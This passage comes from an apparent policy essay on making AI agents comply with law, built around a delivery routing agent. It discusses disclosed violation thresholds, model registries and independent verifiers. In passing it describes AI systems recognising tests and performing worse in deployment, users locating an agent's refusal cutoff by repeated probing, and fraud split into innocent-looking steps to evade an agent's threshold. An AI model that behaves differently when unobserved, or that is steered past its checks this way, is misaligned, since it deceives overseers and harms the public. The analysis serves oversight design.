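A simpler option is to have developers publish which laws their agents follow and how reliably. Kolt and colleagues list probabilistic specifications as one way to state how well an AI system complies with the law. For the routing agent, a developer might report that it tested the agent on the parking codes of 50 cities, that 2 percent of the planned stops were illegal, and that the agent refused 99.9 percent of requests to falsify drivers' working hours. Published model specifications don't contain figures like these. With such figures, a city could compare developers, and a verifier could repeat the tests.

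A developer can make such figures look better by choosing easy tests. AI systems can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, as Kolt and colleagues note, so they may do worse in ordinary work than a high score suggests. The violation rate in real use would be more informative, but measuring it requires logs that the delivery company owns.

Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023 that developers also register their most advanced models with the government. Developers would disclose each model's size, training data, test history and known risks. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a worker may legally work in the country. The government could then stop most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. Such a registry could easily record each model's violation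 threshold too.

The three authors want these disclosures to go only to the government. Officials would learn more about the models, but the public couldn't hold anyone to account for the thresholds. Even the rules for official reviews can be secret. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the federal government's framework for reviewing advanced models.

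Hadfield also wants agents to carry public identification, so that anyone with a legal claim can find out who is responsible for the agent. If the delivery company had to display its routing agent's registration number on its vans, the resident stuck behind one could look up whom to complain to.

### Would people violate up to the line?

If a developer announces that its agents tolerate any violation scoring 5 or less, some companies will plan violations that score 4.9. One respondent to the British consultation on automated vehicles predicted the same for a published speeding margin. The legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen pointed out in 1984 that the law could in theory avoid this by giving the public a strict rule and officials a more lenient one, as long as the public didn't know about the lenient one. The Internal Revenue Service does something similar by keeping secret the formula that helps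 it choose which tax returns to audit.

Secrecy works less well for an agent, because its users can test it. If seriousness runs from 0 to 100 and the agent answers consistently, each well-chosen request halves the range where the cutoff could be, so ten requests locate it to within a tenth of a point. A fleet operator could do this quickly, but the resident behind the van has no access to the agent, so the threshold would stay secret mainly from the people it harms.

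Publishing a violation threshold does little harm if the arbiter is content for everyone to reach it. A city that allows 40 double-parked stops a day per block should expect companies to use all 40. Publishing it causes problems when the arbiter has set a lenient threshold on the assumption that most people will stay well below it, as police do with speeding. Such an arbiter should tighten the threshold before publishing it.

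Publishing how often an agent fails is also safer than publishing which requests get through. For example, a Chinese technical standard that Hadfield and Clark describe requires a generative AI model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it should refuse, but knowing that figure doesn't help anyone find the questions it fails to refuse.

Disclosing thresholds requires more caution for protected laws. A fraudster who knows that an agent stops only when the chance of fraud exceeds one in a thousand can try to split a scheme into steps that each look innocent. A developer could publish the list of protected laws and the overall failure rate, but show the exact thresholds only to a verifier and a regulator.

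### A verifier for the routing agent

Suppose the city requires delivery companies to have their agents verified against its limit of 40 stops. If each company picks its own verifier, one verifier will probably attract clients by not counting stops under a minute, and the others will have to do the same. The city would then have moved the capture problem from the delivery companies to the verifiers, where fewer people would notice it.

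A verifier would add real independence if the city assigned it, paid it from a common fund, gave it access to the agents' logs and let it publish its findings without a company's consent. The city should also recheck a sample of blocks itself, since the FAA's experience shows the risk of a supervisor knowing less than those it supervises. Even then, the verifier can only report whether the agents comply with the limit of 40. If the council set a bad limit to please the delivery companies, even an honest verifier will certify the agents that comply with it.

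The cost seems manageable. If the six companies on the street each run 1,000 vans, a yearly levy of $60 per van would raise $360,000. That would pay for a few testers, and no company could replace them for finding too many double-parked vans.
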